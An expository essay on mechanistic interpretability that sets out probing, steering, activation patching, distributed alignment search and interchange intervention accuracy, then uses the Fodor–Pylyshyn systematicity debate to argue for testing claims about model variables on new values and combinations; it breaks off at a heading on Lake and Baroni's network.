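# Systematicity as a standard for trusting interpretability claims about model variables

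## How researchers find and test variables inside a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research aimed at explaining what a trained neural network computes between its input and its output. Researchers often claim that a pattern of internal activity represents something specific, such as the first number in a sum or the truth of a sentence. People can use a correct claim to predict what the network will do on untested inputs, but they will be overconfident if they rely on a false one.

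Systematicity is a demanding standard under which researchers should trust a claim about a model variable only if they can set the corresponding pattern by hand and get the predicted effect. This must work even at values that were not used to find the pattern, and in new combinations with other variables. The standard builds on ordinary methods for finding a variable inside a network and changing it.

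### Activity, directions and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model has a list of numbers for every token, called the token's hidden state. Olmo-3-7B, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. This list is a vector, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

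A direction in the space of hidden states is a vector w of length one. To read a hidden state h along w, researchers multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add the products, which gives a single number, w·h. Several directions together span a subspace, and reading h there gives a short list of numbers. A single neuron is the direction that picks out one entry of h. Researchers study directions in general because a network can spread one quantity over many neurons and use each neuron for several quantities. They call a direction or subspace a feature when they think it stands for something, and they call the quantity it supposedly stands for a model variable.

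The easiest way to look for a variable is with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict the variable from the hidden state. A linear probe is a direction plus a threshold. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) trained thousands of linear probes on versions of Olmo-3-7B as the models added multi-digit numbers. Some predicted the carry, the 1 that moves to the next column when a column adds up to ten or more. At the last token of the question, these probes identified the carry into a column correctly 71 to 74 percent of the time, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value would be correct 57 percent of the time, so the hidden state holds some information about the carry.

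A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters into a pond. Someone with good enough instruments could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. They adopt three criteria for representation that Jacqueline Harding set out in 2023: the activity must carry information about the thing, the system must use that information in its task, and it must be possible for the activity to misrepresent the thing. A successful probe is evidence only that the first criterion is met.

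### Interventions

Researchers test whether a model uses a variable by overwriting part of its hidden state during a run and observing the output. The crudest method is ablation, which erases a component or a direction. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, applied it to small networks that complete strings of nested brackets. Closing the brackets correctly depends on knowing which open bracket came last. Probes could also recover the depth, or number of open brackets, but erasing the depth directions did not hurt the networks' performance on the harder versions of the task. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for blocking a random link.

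The network may still use depth, though. When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs to the attention mechanism instead, they found signs that depth and distance help to compute that link. An ablation shows little more than whether the network needs a particular direction at a particular place.

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden state to shift the model's behaviour. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested whether the direction that best reads a concept also best steers it. They used the rule h → h + a‖h‖w, where ‖h‖ is the length of the hidden state, a sets the strength and w is the direction. For truthfulness and sentiment in three models, the best reading and steering directions differed in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering with the carry probes worked even less well. Dalton moved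 the hidden state along a probe's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry, and this favoured the altered answer no more than an equally large move in random directions did.

Even when steering works, it supports a fairly loose claim. Adding more of a "positive sentiment" direction makes the text more positive, but many different hypotheses about the direction would predict that. Claims about variables are usually more specific. If a feature holds the carry when a model adds numbers, flipping it from 0 to 1 should raise one particular digit by one and, in suitably chosen sums, leave every other digit unchanged.

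An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, tests whether a model uses the information in one of its components. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and saves its activity, then runs it on "The capital of Germany is" but overwrites one component with the saved values from the French run. If the answer changes from Berlin to Paris, that component carries information the model uses to answer. The researcher doesn't have to guess which numbers encode France, because the values come from the model's own run on the French prompt. For the same reason, the method can only install values that some actual input produces.

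### The same-or-different circuit

A researcher gets the prediction that an interchange tests by writing down a high-level causal model, which is a set of named variables with a rule for computing each from the others. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a small circuit for a task that psychologists give to infants and animals. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must judge whether both pairs show the same relation. If one pair is two diamonds and the other is two different faces, the correct answer is "no", because only the diamonds match.

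The circuit has four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. B1 is 1 if A1 equals A2, and 0 otherwise. B2 does the same job for A3 and A4. The output C is 1 if B1 equals B2. Here is an interchange on B2, worked through:

| Run | Inputs A1–A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source input | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Base input, with B2 copied from the source | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

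In the last row, the second pair of inputs still doesn't match, but C has the value it would have if the pair did match. B2 now misrepresents the inputs, which is a small example of Harding's third criterion.

A network could give the right answer on all sixteen inputs without computing B1 or B2, for instance by storing the answers in a table, so correct answers don't show that the circuit describes the network. Geiger and colleagues build a tiny network by hand that the circuit does describe. Its first hidden layer has four units. Two of them compute max(0, x1 − x2) and max(0, x2 − x1), and the other two do the same for x3 and x4. The first two units hold equal values exactly when x1 and x2 match, so together they represent B1, and the other two represent B2. The layer's values are (0, 0, 0, 1) on the base input and (0, 0, 0, 0) on the source input. Copying the source's last two values into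 the base run changes the layer to (0, 0, 0, 0), and the rest of the network then computes "same", as the circuit predicts.

If the circuit and the network agree in this way under every such intervention, whether on B1, B2 or both, the circuit is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that changing the network and then translating the result into the circuit's terms gives the same answer as translating the change first and then making it in the circuit.

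### Scoring the match

Trained networks rarely match a circuit perfectly, so researchers report a proportion. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of tested swaps after which the network's output agrees with the high-level model's. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, give a general definition. For one variable, B2, and one candidate feature F, it comes to

accuracy = (1/n) Σ 1[ network(base; F ← F(source)) = circuit(base; B2 ← B2(source)) ]

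where the sum runs over n pairs of base and source inputs and the bracket counts 1 when the two outputs agree.

The number means little without a baseline. The circuit's 16 inputs give 256 base–source pairs. In half of these, the base and source have the same B2, so the swap should change nothing. Copying an irrelevant component in a network that answers correctly would therefore score 50 percent. The baseline depends on the test set. Dalton used only pairs with opposite carries, where a swap that does nothing scores zero.

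As a post from the Stanford AI Lab points out, a network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still fall short on this measure. Such a network has found a good solution that differs from the proposed one. The average score also doesn't show where failures occur, so *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) runs the swap on every ordered pair in a sample of inputs and sorts the inputs into groups whose members almost always swap correctly with one another. Chang, Datla and Goldfeld (2026) write in *PLOT* that a high score supports the proposed match on the evaluated pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

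### Distributed alignment search

In the hand-built network one can see which units to swap. In a trained network nobody knows, and the variable may not line up with any group of neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) to deal with this. They motivate it with a network that computes the logical AND of two inputs. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

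h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2
h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2

The network answers "true" when h1 + h2 exceeds 1.8, and it is always right. If a researcher runs it on the base input (0, 1) but imports the value of x1 from the source input (1, 1), the answer should become "true". Copying the unit h1 gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the answer is still "false". But if the researcher first rotates the hidden state back by 20 degrees, its coordinates are x1 and x2 themselves, and copying the first one changes the base from (0, 1) to (1, 1). Undoing the rotation gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, so the network answers "true". The second copy works because x1 lies along a direction that combines both units, rather than in a single neuron.

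In a real network the right rotation is unknown, so DAS learns it:

1. Choose a layer and a token position, and decide how many dimensions k to allot to the variable.
2. Build examples, each with a base input, a source input and the output that the high-level model gives after the swap.
3. Run the network on both inputs, rotate both hidden states, copy k coordinates from source to base, rotate back, and let the run continue.
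4. Compare the network's output with the predicted one and adjust the rotation a little to shrink the error. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. Repeat over many examples, then compute the interchange intervention accuracy.

If the columns of a matrix W are the k learned directions, the swap replaces the base hidden state with h_base + WWᵀ(h_source − h_base). This gives the base state the source's component within the subspace and leaves everything orthogonal to the subspace unchanged.

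On a small network that had learned the same-or-different task, DAS reached accuracies of up to 100 percent for B1 and B2 in the first hidden layer. A search over groups of neurons reached at most 60 percent. These scores come from the same data used to train the rotation, so they are probably higher than they would be on new data.

The paper's other experiment, which had a less neat result, used BERT, an older language model. The researchers had trained it further to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace with a perfect score for the variable "the first word entails the second". Geiger and colleagues could then split that subspace almost perfectly into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The swaps had succeeded because copying both words also copies the relation between them, so a perfect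 score doesn't by itself show that a subspace encodes the relation separately from the words. The same attempt to split the equality subspace stayed near chance, which is decent evidence that the small network does encode sameness apart from the objects.

### When the search fits too well

A learned search can also succeed by overfitting its training examples. Dalton, who ran such a search for the carry, had 1,024 training pairs to fit a rotation in 4,096 dimensions, which has about 8.4 million adjustable numbers. With that many adjustable numbers, a search may find a subspace that pushes the output the right way only on those pairs. In the 2023 DAS paper, Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running the method on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the same-or-different task. Accuracy did not rise with small hidden layers, but it climbed as the hidden layer grew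 to orders of magnitude more units than the sixteen input numbers. The networks were untrained, so the search must have produced the gain from random structure.

The usual safeguard is to score on pairs that were not used for fitting. Chang and colleagues keep three sets, one for fitting, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Testing on held-out pairs can expose a bad result. Dalton's subspaces took up about half of the hidden state, yet they produced the predicted answer on only 1.6 percent of 64 held-out pairs for an early training checkpoint and 12.5 percent for the final model. Dalton leaves several explanations open, including that the location was poorly chosen, that the optimization failed, or that the model does not use a carry in the schoolbook sense.

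But fresh pairs usually come from the same pool of inputs and values that researchers used to find the feature. Geiger, Harding and Icard worry that a variable may exist only on that narrow range of inputs, and that this danger grows as search methods become more powerful. Under mild conditions, a search that can use any mapping can in principle match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The three imagine a child who passes the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If the child then fails with arrows that point up or down, the inner state that looked like B2 would turn out to represent, at best, sameness within some limited domain. Yet every swap between trials with shapes and faces might have worked. So a high score on the tested inputs leaves open what the feature represents.

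## Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument about systematic thought, and the replies

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that human and animal minds have few gaps in abilities that people expect to be general, and that the structure of mental representations explains why. A child who could judge sameness for shapes and faces but not for arrows would have such a gap. Fodor and Pylyshyn were classicists, who held that thinking consists of operations on symbols, roughly as in an ordinary computer. They directed the argument at connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. Today's language models descend from such networks.

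Classicists and connectionists agree that internal states represent things in the world, but disagree about how those states relate to one another. According to Fodor and Pylyshyn, the only basic relation between two representations in a connectionist network is causal, with activity in one raising or lowering activity in the other. In a classical system, one representation can also be part of another, and the system's operations depend on how the parts fit together.

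Fodor and Pylyshyn's example is the inference from "A and B" to "A". A network can make it with a node labelled "A&B" that excites a node labelled "A". A classical machine instead follows the rule that whenever a string of the form P&Q appears on its tape, it writes P. This rule also covers C&D and every other conjunction, while the network needs a separate connection for each. The network's labels are only there for human readers, and changing them would not change what it does, even though the letter A appears inside "A&B". Interpretability researchers run a similar risk when they give a feature a name like "John as the agent", because the feature may not have parts that match the parts of the name. Spreading the node over many neurons doesn't solve this, because the parts of a pattern need not represent anything by themselves.

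### The argument step by step

The argument goes roughly like this, where aRb means that a stands in the relation R to b:

1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think aRb can also think bRa.
2. This regularity is no accident, so a theory of the mind has to explain it.
3. Representations with reusable parts would explain it.
4. Nothing about connectionist networks, as such, would explain it.
5. So the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations. At most, a network is the hardware on which a classical system runs.

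The evidence for systematic thought starts with language. Fodor and Pylyshyn imagine someone who learns English by memorizing an enormous phrase book. Because each entry can be learned without the others, this person might be able to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers who can say that John loves the girl can always say that the girl loves John. (Vocabulary does work like a phrase book, because a person can know the word "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer".) If understanding a sentence involves having the thought it expresses, then thought must be systematic too. Fodor and Pylyshyn call a mind with arbitrary gaps "punctate", such as one that can think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others.

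Fodor and Pylyshyn extend the claim that thought is systematic to animals. If animal minds were punctate, many animals should be able to learn to pick the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, but never the one in which the triangle is larger. They grant that this is an empirical question and bet that such animals are rare. They expect exceptions where a stimulus has special ecological importance, such as the shape of a predator.

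The premise is about which thoughts people are able to have, not which ones they believe. Queloz, in *Beyond Interpretability and Explainability*, cites Fodor's 1998 clarification that someone who thinks that humans walk dogs must be able to think that dogs walk humans, but need not actually think so.

Reusable parts explain the pattern simply. If the thought that John loves the girl contains one representation for John, one for loving and one for the girl, and either person can fill either role, then anyone who can form this thought has what they need to form the thought that the girl loves John. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed a scheme that uses features for combinations of a person and a role, so the same thought would be the set {John-agent, loves, the-girl-patient}. Fodor and Pylyshyn object that "John-agent" and "John-patient" are separate, unstructured features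 on this scheme, no more related to each other than either is to "has-a-handle", so a mind could have one and lack the other.

A connectionist could answer by building only networks that have a bRa node whenever they have an aRb node. Fodor and Pylyshyn agree that this is possible, but argue that stipulating that all minds are systematic doesn't explain why they are. Classical architecture was the only mechanism they knew of that could explain it.

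### Having a pattern and explaining it

Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this last point with a language of four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. Suppose every speaker knows all four. One speaker might store them as a list of four separate entries, while another might store the names a and b, the relation R, and a rule that any name can go on either side of R. The two speakers behave identically, and the list is probably more efficient for such a small language.

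But nothing about a list requires it to be complete. These four sentences can form 15 different non-empty lists, and the one that leaves out only bRa is as much a list as the full one. The rule allows only three repertoires: a speaker who knows only the name a has aRa, a speaker who knows only b has bRb, and a speaker who knows both names has all four sentences. So if observers met thousands of speakers and never found one who had aRb but lacked bRa, the rule would explain this, whereas it would be a coincidence if the speakers relied on lists. Adding a new name c would also require five more entries in the list, while a speaker with the rule would need to learn only the name.

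Goodale and Mascarenhas allow that a brain might physically store the sentences as a list even though the best explanation of the overall pattern mentions a rule. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know why a whole population of minds lacks gaps, but an interpretability researcher usually wants to know what is inside one trained network. If that network holds four separate entries, it has no variable for "the name on the left", however regular its behaviour is.

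### Productivity, compositionality and inference

Classicists had an older argument from productivity, the ability to think indefinitely many different thoughts. Productivity differs from systematicity, since the four-sentence language is fully systematic but finite. Connectionists could reject the productivity argument by denying that human abilities are unbounded. David Rumelhart and James McClelland, two leading connectionists, pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn blamed limited memory, and noted that people have no trouble with the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built, in which each new clause attaches to the one before. They then set productivity aside, since they could reach the same conclusion from systematicity, which is a weaker premise.

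A language is compositional to the extent that a word contributes the same meaning to every expression it appears in, so that the meanings of the parts and their arrangement determine the meaning of the whole. Idioms are the standard exception, since knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "kicked the bucket". Systematicity concerns which abilities occur together, and Fodor and Pylyshyn think it depends on compositionality. Understanding "John loves the girl" prepares a person to understand "the girl loves John" only if "loves" means the same in both.

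The connectionist Paul Smolensky doubted that a concept has the same representation in every context. One could try to isolate the representation of coffee by comparing "can with coffee" and "can without coffee", but the result would probably differ if "tree" or "man" replaced "can". He thought these versions of coffee bear only a family resemblance to one another. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied with an inference. Turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This is valid because "slower than" names the same relation throughout. Two relations that are merely similar, such as both being transitive, wouldn't be enough. "Furrier than" is also transitive, but if turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are furrier than Ferraris, nothing follows about turtles and Ferraris. The exchange matters for claims about directions in a language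 model because a researcher who finds a direction for a concept in one kind of sentence can't assume that the same direction represents the concept in others.

Inferential coherence is systematicity applied to reasoning. People who can infer P from "P and Q and R" can also infer it from "P and Q". A network with a separate node for each conjunction could have one ability without the other. It could also handle premises with one, three or five conjuncts and fail on those with two, four or six, though minds like that don't seem to exist.

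### Can a network have constituents?

The argument leaves connectionists with a dilemma. If a network's representations have no constituent structure, the network doesn't explain systematicity. If they do, the network merely implements a classical system and adds nothing new to psychology. Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) pressed this dilemma against Smolensky in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*.

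Some critics thought the dilemma rests on a caricature of connectionism. Chater and Oaksford (1990) pointed out in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture* that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations into networks since at least 1981, so structure could hardly divide the two camps.

Smolensky accepted that a network theory of thought must explain systematicity, and he tried to do so. In his scheme, the network combines a vector for each role, such as the lover, with a vector for whoever fills it, then adds the resulting patterns to represent the whole thought. The same vector for John can be used whether he is the lover or the one loved. Fodor and McLaughlin replied that the sum doesn't contain its parts. By their definition, which Aydede quotes in *Language of Thought*, one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it is physically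 present whenever the other is. They argued that the vector for John is not present in this way when the network holds the summed pattern, so it cannot cause anything and the network's processes cannot be sensitive to it.

The conclusion about causes is the weak point, since Aydede observes that Fodor and McLaughlin support it only by asking how else a process could respond to structure. The rotated network that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to motivate distributed alignment search is a small counterexample. Researchers can swap the value of its first input in the hidden layer, even though neither hidden unit holds that value by itself, so a quantity can have its own effects without having its own physical location. This doesn't show that networks learn to store thoughts this way, but it turns an argument about what is possible into a question researchers can test by intervention.

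The philosopher Tim van Gelder offered a more general defence. Classical representations are concatenative, meaning that the parts sit side by side in the whole, as words do in a sentence. He argued that a representation could instead be functionally compositional, so that a reliable procedure builds it from its parts and another recovers them, even though the parts don't appear in it. A numerical code shows how this works. Let John be 1, loves be 2 and Mary be 3, and use these numbers as powers of the first three primes:

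John loves Mary = 2¹ × 3² × 5³ = 2,250
Mary loves John = 2³ × 3² × 5¹ = 360

The numeral 2,250 contains no visible symbol for John, but factoring it recovers every word and its position. Exchanging the exponents of 2 and 5 turns 2,250 into 360, and the same operation would reverse any other sentence in the code.

Aydede thinks such a scheme does not escape the dilemma. He argues that if a network's representations have combinatorial structure and its processes respond to that structure, the network has a language of thought, whether or not the parts lie side by side. Lormand reaches a similar view in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, where he distinguishes implementing a language of thought at all from implementing one that classicists had already designed. This seems right, and it makes much of the dispute about which side can claim the successful models. Neither side conceded, however.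 Niklasson and van Gelder complained in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) that it was generally unclear whether the proposed networks met the challenge, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still maintained that Smolensky's solution fails.

### Do classical systems guarantee systematicity?

Fodor and McLaughlin also set a stricter requirement, that an architecture must make systematicity a matter of natural law. A network that just happens to be systematic would not satisfy it. They argued that people can wire a network to represent both aRb and bRa, or only one of them, and that connectionist theory is "absolutely indifferent" between these options. Hadley, a computer scientist at Simon Fraser University, replied that in whatever sense classical systems meet this requirement, some networks meet it too.

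The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa argued that a classical architecture doesn't guarantee systematicity. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, describe his example, a symbol-writing machine whose vocabulary is John, Mary, Jane, loves, hates and fears. Its program lets it write "John loves Mary", "John loves Jane" and "Mary loves Jane", but none of the reverse sentences. The machine is classical because it builds complex expressions out of parts, and the meanings of the parts determine the meanings of the wholes. Yet it can represent John's loving Mary but not Mary's loving John.

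The problem remains with a richer grammar. If the grammar lets the machine put "not" in front of any sentence, then a machine that can represent a sentence can also represent its negation, the negation of that, and so on. These sentences are systematically related, but not in the way that "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John" are. A classicist can add that the mind's grammar has no such gaps. Aizawa compares this to Ptolemy's astronomy, which put the Earth at the centre and needed a special assumption to explain why Mercury and Venus never appear opposite the Sun. In Copernicus's system, this fact follows from the basic layout. A classicist who adds that there are no gaps is making the same kind of special assumption as Ptolemy, and so is a connectionist who stipulates the same about networks.

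The best classicist answer is that symbolic systems are systematic by default. Goodale and Mascarenhas concede that a symbolic system can have gaps, but its designer has to put them there. To allow "John loves Mary" but block "Mary loves John", the designer must sort the names into classes and write a rule that treats the classes differently, which is more complex than a rule that treats all names alike. A network that represents one of these sentences does not represent the other by default.

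This is a reasonable ground for preferring the classical explanation, though it falls well short of a law of nature. Connectionists can use it too. If simplicity favours rules without gaps, a training process that favours simple solutions might push networks towards such rules. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) otherwise side with the classicists, but in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* they accept something close to this. They write that a single network with compositional abilities would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. Such a method would be the enforcing mechanism that Fodor and Pylyshyn could not find among connectionist proposals in 1988. Eponon and colleagues are less persuasive when they dismiss techniques such as training on human feedback as the modern equivalent of Ptolemy's extra assumption, because training physically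 changes the network, whereas Ptolemy's assumption changed only the theory.

The philosopher Robert Cummins questioned the step from systematic abilities to sentence-like representations. Many abilities outside language are systematic. For example, a person who can imagine a cup to the left of a plate can also imagine the plate to the left of the cup. A mental map or picture would explain this at least as well as a mental sentence, since its parts can trade places. Cummins argued that each domain has its own structure, so by Fodor and Pylyshyn's reasoning each might call for a different kind of representation. Classicists can answer that sentences can describe spatial layouts too. But such a sentence encodes a structure it doesn't share, so classicists should also accept networks that encode the structure of sentences without sharing it.

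McLaughlin returned to the debate in 2009 with *Systematicity redux*, which defends the original challenge against critics who deny that thought is systematic or say they don't understand the claim. The defense may support the claim for core cases like John and the girl, but we still can't safely assume that every domain is systematic, or systematic in the same way. Whether a network is systematic is therefore a separate question for arithmetic, sentence roles and spatial layout.

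### The Generality Constraint

A related idea in philosophy makes systematicity part of having a concept. Gareth Evans, in a 1982 book that Queloz quotes, pictured each thought as the point where two series cross. The thought that John is happy belongs to one series with the thoughts that John is sad and John is tall, and to another with the thoughts that Harry is happy and Mary is happy. Evans's Generality Constraint holds that a person who can think that a is F must be able to think that a is G, for every property G that the person can conceive of. Having the concept F likewise requires being able to think that b is F, for every b that one can think about. So a thinker with ideas of ten people and twenty properties must be capable of 200 such thoughts.

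Fodor took systematicity to be a fact about the minds that happen to exist, and thought a mind with a gap was conceivable. Evans thought a gap would show that the thinker never had the concept. Queloz adapts an example from the philosopher Andy Clark to show the appeal of Evans's view. Suppose an engineer promises a thinking robot and delivers a machine that says "The cat is on the mat" whenever there is a cat on a mat, and does nothing else. Few people would say that this robot thinks but has only one thought. Wittgenstein made a similar point about notation, arguing that if "a" only ever appeared next to one predicate, one could leave it out without losing anything.

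Evans held that a person who thinks that John is happy and that Harry is happy uses the same ability both times, one that comes with having the concept of happiness. He did not infer from this that there are symbols in the head. Martin Davies later turned Evans's idea into a condition on the causes of thought. That condition suits neural networks well, because researchers can ask whether the same internal component is at work both times without first deciding whether to call it a symbol.

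Philosophers disagree about how many combinations of concepts the constraint should cover. Evans exempted category mismatches, such as the thought that Julius Caesar is a prime number. Elisabeth Camp argued in 2004 that he should not have, because people understand such a sentence well enough to call it absurd and to draw conclusions from it, for instance that Caesar is not divisible by four. Queloz lists Camp as a defender of the unrestricted constraint, Imogen Dickie as a defender of a weaker one, and Charles Travis as a critic of the whole idea. Whoever is right, researchers need to list the admissible combinations before running a test, because if they can dismiss any awkward result as a category mistake, they will never find a gap.

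Animals raise another problem for the constraint. Honeybees seem to combine information about the direction and distance of food flexibly, but hardly anyone expects a bee to combine everything it can represent with everything else. Peter Carruthers concluded in 2009 that the full constraint is too strong, and that a concept need only combine with some of the thinker's other concepts. Camp, writing about animals in the same year, required that a thinker be able to entertain many of the possible recombinations, and to do so when the thing it is thinking about is not present. Both proposals make having a concept more a matter of degree. It seems sensible to treat networks the same way, provided that researchers report which combinations work rather than only that the concept is present.

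Humans also have lapses in systematicity. Goodale and Mascarenhas note that a bad experience with someone called Bill could make a person stumble over one sentence but not another of the same form. Classicists attribute this to performance, the use of an ability under particular conditions, and maintain that the underlying competence is systematic. The distinction is legitimate, but it can excuse almost any failure unless there is independent evidence that performance is to blame. Fodor and Pylyshyn offer some for language, where people get better at hard sentences when they have more time, more motivation, or a pencil and paper. A failure that disappears when the task gets easier looks like a limit on resources. If it persists for a particular pair of words, however short the sentence, the ability seems to rest on a list of cases that lacks that pair.

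Some apparent gaps in systematicity are also failures of retrieval, not representation. Queloz mentions that Gemini 1.5, an older Google model, could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This failure doesn't by itself show that the model couldn't represent the fact when given it.

### What remains for judging networks

Queloz argues that people use "the systematicity of thought" for several different things. It can mean that the contents of thought are built from recombinable parts, or that the abilities of actual thinkers come in clusters. It can also mean an ideal that thinkers strive for, which includes being consistent, coherent and economical with principles. Queloz's later *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses and describes a "hard" version of the challenge that networks still fail. The ideal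 is separate from the sense that concerns model variables, because a language model could represent people and roles with perfectly reusable parts and still contradict itself from one conversation to the next.

The ambiguity helps explain why recent authors disagree about whether networks have met the 1988 challenge. Queloz considers it largely met, because newer networks do well on tests of recombination. Goodale and Mascarenhas say it still stands, partly because they dispute some of those results, and partly because they think the challenge demands an explanation, which no amount of correct behaviour can provide. Their second reason is consistent with Fodor and Pylyshyn, who never denied that a network could behave systematically.

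The conclusion that networks can at best implement classical systems matters much less to interpretability researchers than it did to psychologists. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the inner workings of an implementation were irrelevant to a theory of the mind, but those workings are what interpretability researchers study. If a language model contains reusable representations of who did what to whom, finding them is a discovery about the model, whether or not its architecture is called classical.

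Researchers can still use a conditional claim from the argument, even if thought in general isn't systematic. If a network handles new combinations because it stores the parts separately and reuses them, then each stored part should do the same job wherever it occurs. Of the two speakers of the four-sentence language, tampering with the stored name a would affect aRa, aRb and bRa together in the one with the rule, while tampering with one entry in the other's list would affect only one sentence. A researcher who says that a feature represents "the agent" is claiming that the network is like the speaker with the rule, and is therefore committed to the same predictions. If the feature works for "John loves the girl" but fails for "the girl loves John", the researcher may still be able to defend a narrower claim, such as that the feature represents John as the agent.

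## Systematic behaviour and systematic representation

In Goodale and Mascarenhas's four-sentence language, the speaker with a rule and the speaker with a list sound the same. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that research on neural networks often overlooks this problem. A network has behavioural systematicity if it gives correct outputs for new combinations of familiar parts, and representational systematicity if it produces its outputs using internal representations of the parts and their roles. Most of the benchmarks that cite Fodor and Pylyshyn test only behaviour.

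Psychologists have found that an animal can pass a test without understanding the concept being tested. In a common test of sameness, an animal sees two red shapes and must then choose two blue shapes over one red and one blue. Some animals pass, but Vegner and colleagues describe later experiments in which certain animals were responding only to how varied the items were, without comparing relations. Conversely, a child who understands something may still fail a test of it because they are distracted or bored.

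### Hadley's three levels

How much a correct answer shows depends on how new the combination is. In 1994, Hadley distinguished three levels of systematicity by comparing the sentences a network can handle with those in its training data:

| Level | Training sentences | New sentence the network can handle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John", "Mary loves Jim" | "Mary loves John" |
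| Quasi | The same, plus sentences with embedded clauses, such as "John knows that Jim loves Mary" | "Jim knows that Mary loves John" |
| Strong | The same, plus sentences in which Ann loves someone but nobody loves Ann | "Jim knows that Mary loves Ann" |

Weak systematicity covers new combinations in which every word appears in a position it had in training. Quasi-systematicity extends this to embedded clauses. Only strong systematicity requires the network to use a word in a position that the word never had in training.

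A network can be weakly systematic without any reusable representation of John. Suppose it has the unrelated features "John-agent" and "John-patient" that Fodor and Pylyshyn objected to. Training on "Mary loves Jim" gives it Mary-agent, and "Jim loves John" gives it John-patient. Together, these features are all it needs for "Mary loves John". It would fail on "Mary loves Ann", because nothing in its training produced an Ann-patient feature.

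Strong systematicity was hard to find in early networks. Phillips, in *Strong Systematicity within Connectionism*, wrote that connectionist models had generalized over structured material, but not clearly across positions in a sentence. Hadley and Hayward (1995) then reported a network that did, in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*. Two-thirds of its nouns appeared in training only as subjects or only as objects. After only about 1,000 training sentences, the network correctly interpreted thousands of sentences that put those nouns in new positions.

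This test is hard to run on a large language model, because researchers rarely know which words appeared in which positions in its training text. Vegner and colleagues suggest that claims of strong behavioural systematicity may have to be limited to networks that researchers train themselves.

### SCAN and COGS

SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni introduced in 2018, is a set of 20,910 commands built from 13 words. A network must translate each command into actions, so that "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. Researchers divide the commands into training and test sets in several ways, and Vegner and colleagues find that these divisions test different levels of systematicity.

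A random division probably tests only weak systematicity. Even when it withholds 98 percent of the commands, each test command without an "and" appears in the training set about eight times on average, presumably inside longer commands. A test on longer action sequences than any in training requires at least quasi-systematicity. In the most demanding division, the network sees one verb only by itself during training and is then tested on phrases that contain it, like "run twice and jump". This is meant to test strong systematicity, though without embedded clauses. Vegner and colleagues cite a 2018 argument by Jasmijn Bastings and others that even here, simple modelling tricks can produce good scores without structured representations.

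In COGS, the network must translate an English sentence such as "A balloon was drawn by Emma" into a logical formula that records what was drawn and who drew it. In the test set, a noun that appeared only as a subject in training may appear as an object, or clauses may nest more deeply than they did in training. Vegner and colleagues judge that all of these tests, at least as designed, require strong systematicity.

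But ReCOGS, a later version of COGS, showed how much the scores depend on formatting. It removed irrelevant symbols from the formulas and weakened an accidental link between a word's position and the number of its variable. The formulas kept their meanings, yet the same kinds of network did much better on new sentence structures. Neither a low score on COGS nor a high score on SCAN is therefore safe evidence about what a network represents, because the first may reflect the notation and the second may reflect a trick.

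### Lake and Baroni's network

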